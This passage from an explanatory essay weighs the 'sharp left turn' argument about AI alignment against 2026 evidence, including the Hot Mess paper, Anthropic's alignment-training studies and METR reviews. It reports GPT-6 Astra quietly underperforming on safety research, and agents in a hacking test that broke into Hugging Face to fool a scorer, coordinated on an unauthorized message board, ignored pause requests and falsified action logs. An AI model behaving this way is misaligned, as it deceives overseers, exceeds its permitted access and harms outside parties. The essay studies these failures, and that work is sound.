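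Byrnes thinks Pope concentrates on how well ideas pass from one mind to another and neglects how people judge ideas and build on them. He also denies that the shift was a one-time effect of acquiring culture, because Ev would be even more surprised if she came back after another 100,000 years.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think that Ev should be fairly pleased. As Byrnes summarizes their view, humans haven't gone extinct, most people still want children, and our descendants may spread through the universe. Birth rates in most countries are well below replacement, but Ev has not failed completely if humans still roughly serve her purpose. Byrnes answers that it depends on what Ev wanted. If people replaced DNA with a cancer-proof substitute, she might not mind or she might be horrified, and either reaction would be consistent with everything she did as a designer. AI developers could face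 similar surprises, and some might be much worse than low birth rates.

Ev's absence is the story's weakest point as a guide to AI, because developers can watch, inspect and correct their systems while they run. Byrnes grants that this makes a big difference. Developers may also be able to give an AI an explicit goal, which Ev could not do. Byrnes still leans toward pessimism, because he expects people to build AIs that discover things with little supervision, and he doubts that tests before release can show what such an AI will want after years of discoveries.

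Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent the training of models on human feedback, prefers to compare AI training with animal breeding, because breeders choose what they select for. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that if people had bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, they would quite likely have those traits across the range of behavior humans show now. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might fail only at a level far beyond present human abilities, which is a more hopeful view than Yudkowsky's. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano said he relied on comparing evolution both to a training run and to the designer of a learning algorithm, and thought neither comparison was great.

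### The first critical try

Byrnes would bet that the transition will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. His argument works at that speed, but the speed affects what people can do about the danger. Yudkowsky says that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", meaning the first time people run an AI capable enough to kill everyone if misaligned. Developers can't wait for that failure and then train against it, so they have to train on safer systems and hope the results carry over.

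Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems. But he considers the increase in intelligence a drastic distribution shift, and some problems may not appear before it. An AI has no real opportunity to overpower its makers until it is strong enough, and he expects that training it not to take staged opportunities would produce only patches that later fail.

There will be a first critical try even if progress is slow. Suddenness affects how much the AI in that try differs from the last one that people could safely study. If progress came in small steps over years, the two might be very similar, and most of what developers had learned would probably still apply. Much less of it might apply after a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

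Christiano accepts that people must get the critical try right, but objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to claiming that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks they can learn a great deal, because researchers can build and study small-scale alignment failures. He also sees no drastic shift under the foreseeable ways of building AI, since developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. He expects AIs to become useful enough to speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous.

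The two also disagree about deception. Yudkowsky guesses that AI systems will become able to deceive their developers about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, so about half of the problems would first appear in systems that might be hiding them. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception early. If they can't solve it, alignment fails regardless of the later problems, and if they can, they can go on to study those problems. His reply works only if the solution keeps working as systems get smarter, which Yudkowsky disputes.

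In 2022 Christiano expected the world to go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognizable within years, with a real chance that it would take only months. He also warned that companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time.

### Christiano's position in 2026

His estimates have since become much more alarming. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (Christiano, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He called these subjective beliefs, without a precise model behind them. In a November interview, he said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and he saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year if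 there was no slowdown (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, the estimate was based partly on hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. These results also bear on Byrnes's 2025 argument that publicly available models could not yet, to any significant degree, judge ideas and build on them indefinitely. But mathematics is a favorable field for AI because software can check formal proofs, so success there doesn't settle whether an AI could judge its own ideas equally well in economics or philosophy.

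The danger Christiano describes starts with automated AI research, the first of Pope's two routes. AI systems that do research would improve training methods, which would produce systems that are even better at research. Christiano's September statement says that six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. This process doesn't require any single system to make the kind of leap Soares describes. But people would have far less time to learn from each generation before the next arrived, and learning from weaker systems was the basis of Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky in 2022.

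Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find a solution during the acceleration. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now and not resume until their security is good enough to prevent theft. Otherwise, he argues, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its models to a rival that didn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that, apart from the timing, this is remarkably close to the world Christiano might have described in 2016.

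Other researchers still disagree about whether such an acceleration is near. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation Patel published later that November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that such an acceleration would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice.

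## Evidence from AI systems on wrong goals and random errors

Critics charge that nobody can test the MIRI claim, because it allows a model to behave well until the disaster. In 2022 Soares listed what would and would not change his mind, which only partly answers the charge. He expects models to do increasingly well on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, giving people a false sense of security, so he doesn't count good answers to moral questions against his theory. A full superintelligence that had never taken the turn would change his mind, but too late to be useful. Some capability thresholds might change it sooner, but Soares didn't specify them and only hoped to recognize them when he saw them, so nobody can say whether the models of 2026 have passed one.

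This defense has a price. Let $T$ be the theory and $G$ some kind of good behavior in today's models. If $G$ is no evidence against $T$, then

$$P(G \mid T) = P(G \mid \neg T), \quad\text{so}\quad P(\neg G \mid T) = P(\neg G \mid \neg T),$$

and the corresponding bad behavior is no evidence for $T$ either. A pessimist who dismisses a model's good answers to moral questions can't then cite another model's bad answers.

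Present experiments can't test the leap itself, but the reasoning behind it suggests two things to look for in existing systems. First, when a capable system fails, its errors should consistently lead toward something its developers didn't want. Second, trained good behavior should carry over to new situations less well than skill does. Both tests are loose because Yudkowsky's version of the claim applies only once a system's skills extend far beyond its training.

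### Wrong goals or a hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting at random. They did the research in the summer of 2025 through a fellowship program at Anthropic, so the models are old by now: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They generally gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

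$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A model scores 0 if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average but wrong in a different way on each attempt.

The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and safety questions, some about whether the model would accept being switched off. Sonnet 4 gave a different response to one such question nearly every time. The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

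In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In the optimizer experiment, bias fell faster than variance as models grew. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps, which is roughly the reverse of the order MIRI expects. But they trained and tested the models on the same kind of problem, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models would keep the objective under a distribution shift.

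Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. In a blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is 0.40 and its incoherence is 25%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06, its total error is 0.08, but its incoherence is 75%.

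This is RobertM's main complaint in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. By this measure, a superintelligence that nearly always achieved its goals and made occasional random errors would be highly incoherent, while a broken program that prints the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. In ordinary English, "incoherent" suggests something that can't carry out a plan, and the measure doesn't show that. One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

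Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper and originated the "hot mess" theory, accepted the point about the broken program but defended the measure. He argued that if most of a model's error is random, any unintended goal it drifts toward will vary between copies and from moment to moment, so the damage is less likely to accumulate. He made an exception for models that developers had directly trained toward a bad goal. He also apologized for the blog post, which he called sloppy in parts, and revised it.

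His defense is reasonable for the errors the team measured, but less reassuring about deception. RobertM complained that the paper assumes away scheming AI, and Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want. That is true only if the measurements include a situation in which the schemer acts, since a schemer that behaves perfectly in testing makes no errors to classify as bias.

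Question difficulty could explain the finding about reasoning length, since harder questions take longer and also produce more scattered guesses. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were still more incoherent than the shorter ones, with about the same accuracy. Other critics objected that a short chain of reasoning may be able to reach only one or two plausible answers to a given question, while a long one can reach several, so the difference would come from the question rather than the model. Long reasoning may also be more a sign that a model is struggling than a cause of it, because when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

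These objections reflect a disagreement about what can count as evidence on superintelligence. RobertM thinks that experiments on small models provide almost no evidence about it, partly because the smallest models in the optimizer experiment failed through lack of ability, not because they had a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein answers that trends measured in toy systems have often held up to today's models, and he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments. He also denies that the companies' push for agents that can work on long tasks will settle the matter. He says it reduces total error but does not specifically push the remaining error toward either bias or variance.

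One way to change that division is to average several attempts. Averaging $E$ independent attempts divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged, which the team confirmed with o4-mini on science questions. With ten attempts, the larger model in the example above would have a variance of 0.006 and the same squared bias of 0.02, so its incoherence would drop from 75% to about 23%. Averaging is rarely possible for irreversible actions. Where developers can average or check a system's work, though, the remaining errors will mostly be systematic.

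Hägele and colleagues also split bias into two gaps, one between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and another between what the training rewarded and what its developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which had well-defined right answers. They worry that where training objectives are poor, the second gap will come to dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink. Their results are therefore compatible with highly competent systems that have the wrong goals, provided those goals came from training that rewarded the wrong thing.

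### Does alignment training carry over?

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it improved the score on that test but made no difference in separate audits.

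The Anthropic experiments count against the view that trained alignment is always shallow. Soares's fictional company, OpenMind, drilled its system on particular cases, a method that failed to carry over to new situations in the experiments. Teaching a model to reason about other people's dilemmas worked better. But the models only had to cope with a different kind of situation. Soares thinks alignment will break when a system becomes much more capable, and these models didn't become much more capable between training and testing.

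Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the report by Kutasov and colleagues, which compared methods and found some much better than others. Critics who expect alignment to generalize further than capabilities still need to explain why poor results are so common.

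OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, 2026). Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when they presented it as safety research. It didn't say it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

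Astra could evidently do better, since it did better on matched work that was described differently. Random error doesn't explain the gap either, because it would not favor one description over the other. The drop went along with the model's ethical doubts, for instance about teaching other models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. So the values behind the drop may not have been alien, but the model still acted on its own judgment without telling its developers. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

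### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The best sources are OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

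The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in which an agent proves it has broken into a piece of software by retrieving a hidden string, or flag. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

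Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted the flags then, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they were obtained. But the agents had read about the test and believed that the scorer would check this. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, none of this improved the agents' scores.

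Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorization. METR found that over 90% of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours quickly joined in. Some refused and called the attack unethical, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

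The agents made many mistakes. They were wrong about the scorer, interfered with one another's work, ignored requests to pause and sometimes crashed their own runs. But incompetence doesn't explain why hundreds of them worked toward the same end for days. Random errors tend to cancel when many attempts are combined, but here, adding agents made the attack stronger. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the incident a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers didn't intend. The agents had a wrong goal, passing the test by any available means, and they pursued it with considerable skill despite a mistaken belief about what it required.

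Developers use the term reward hacking for getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. OpenAI found that such attempts, including searches for hidden files or the grading code, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced them. The incident is therefore a good example of the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for badly specified training objectives. It doesn't illustrate a sharp left turn well, because the bad behavior had already appeared in training.

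The message board is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind. OpenAI trains some agents to cooperate through an approved channel, and it believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from that training. If so, the agents' skill at cooperating carried over to a setting where the developers had not allowed it, but their respect for the limits on its use often did not.

It is less clear whether the agents were also deceptive. Soon after the attack became public, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that it showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users. A month later, METR reported that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries it noticed were small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was to trick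 the automated scorer, not people, which is dishonest but falls short of a treacherous turn.

OpenAI also reports that, in a test it built after the incident, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The models could therefore behave well, but whether they did depended heavily on the setting. METR couldn't run its own tests on the main model, and its agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material.

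### Safety that depends on weakness

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters for the MIRI argument because models will lose the protection of limited capability as they improve.

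In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien reviewed the year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). They place the OpenAI incident in a rapid sequence that began with agents automating hours of programming work and went on to hacking ability on the level of nation-states. They write that AI agents "started breaking loose" inside OpenAI in May, and that the facts turned out much worse than the company's first announcements had implied. They emphasize that these agents coordinated to cheat, acquired resources and internet access, and made sacrifices for the group. They also mention a similar incident at Anthropic, in which agents manipulated people.

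Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect the pursuit of access and resources, even from agents whose final aim was only to pass a test. METR also describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, some of them under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. These sacrifices fit less well with a drive to survive. The agents that made them often seemed to care more about the collective's chances of beating the scorer than about their own success.

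None of these systems was strong enough to defeat every attempt to stop it, so none of the results tests the claim in the situation it describes. The studies of training are the most relevant to that situation, because developers will probably train stronger systems in similar ways. If training rewards cheating, a stronger system could cheat more effectively. If teaching reasons works better than training on individual cases, developers have a method to test before the first critical try. The Hot Mess results are relevant to whether a stronger system could stay coherent while carrying out a long plan, but the team measured errors on tasks with known answers, and a plan to take over has no known answer to compare against.

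A closer test would be to teach the same restraint to a series of increasingly capable models and measure how far each one applies it outside its training. OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra is a crude version of this test. The more capable model did worse, but OpenAI compared only two models and did not try to hold their training constant.
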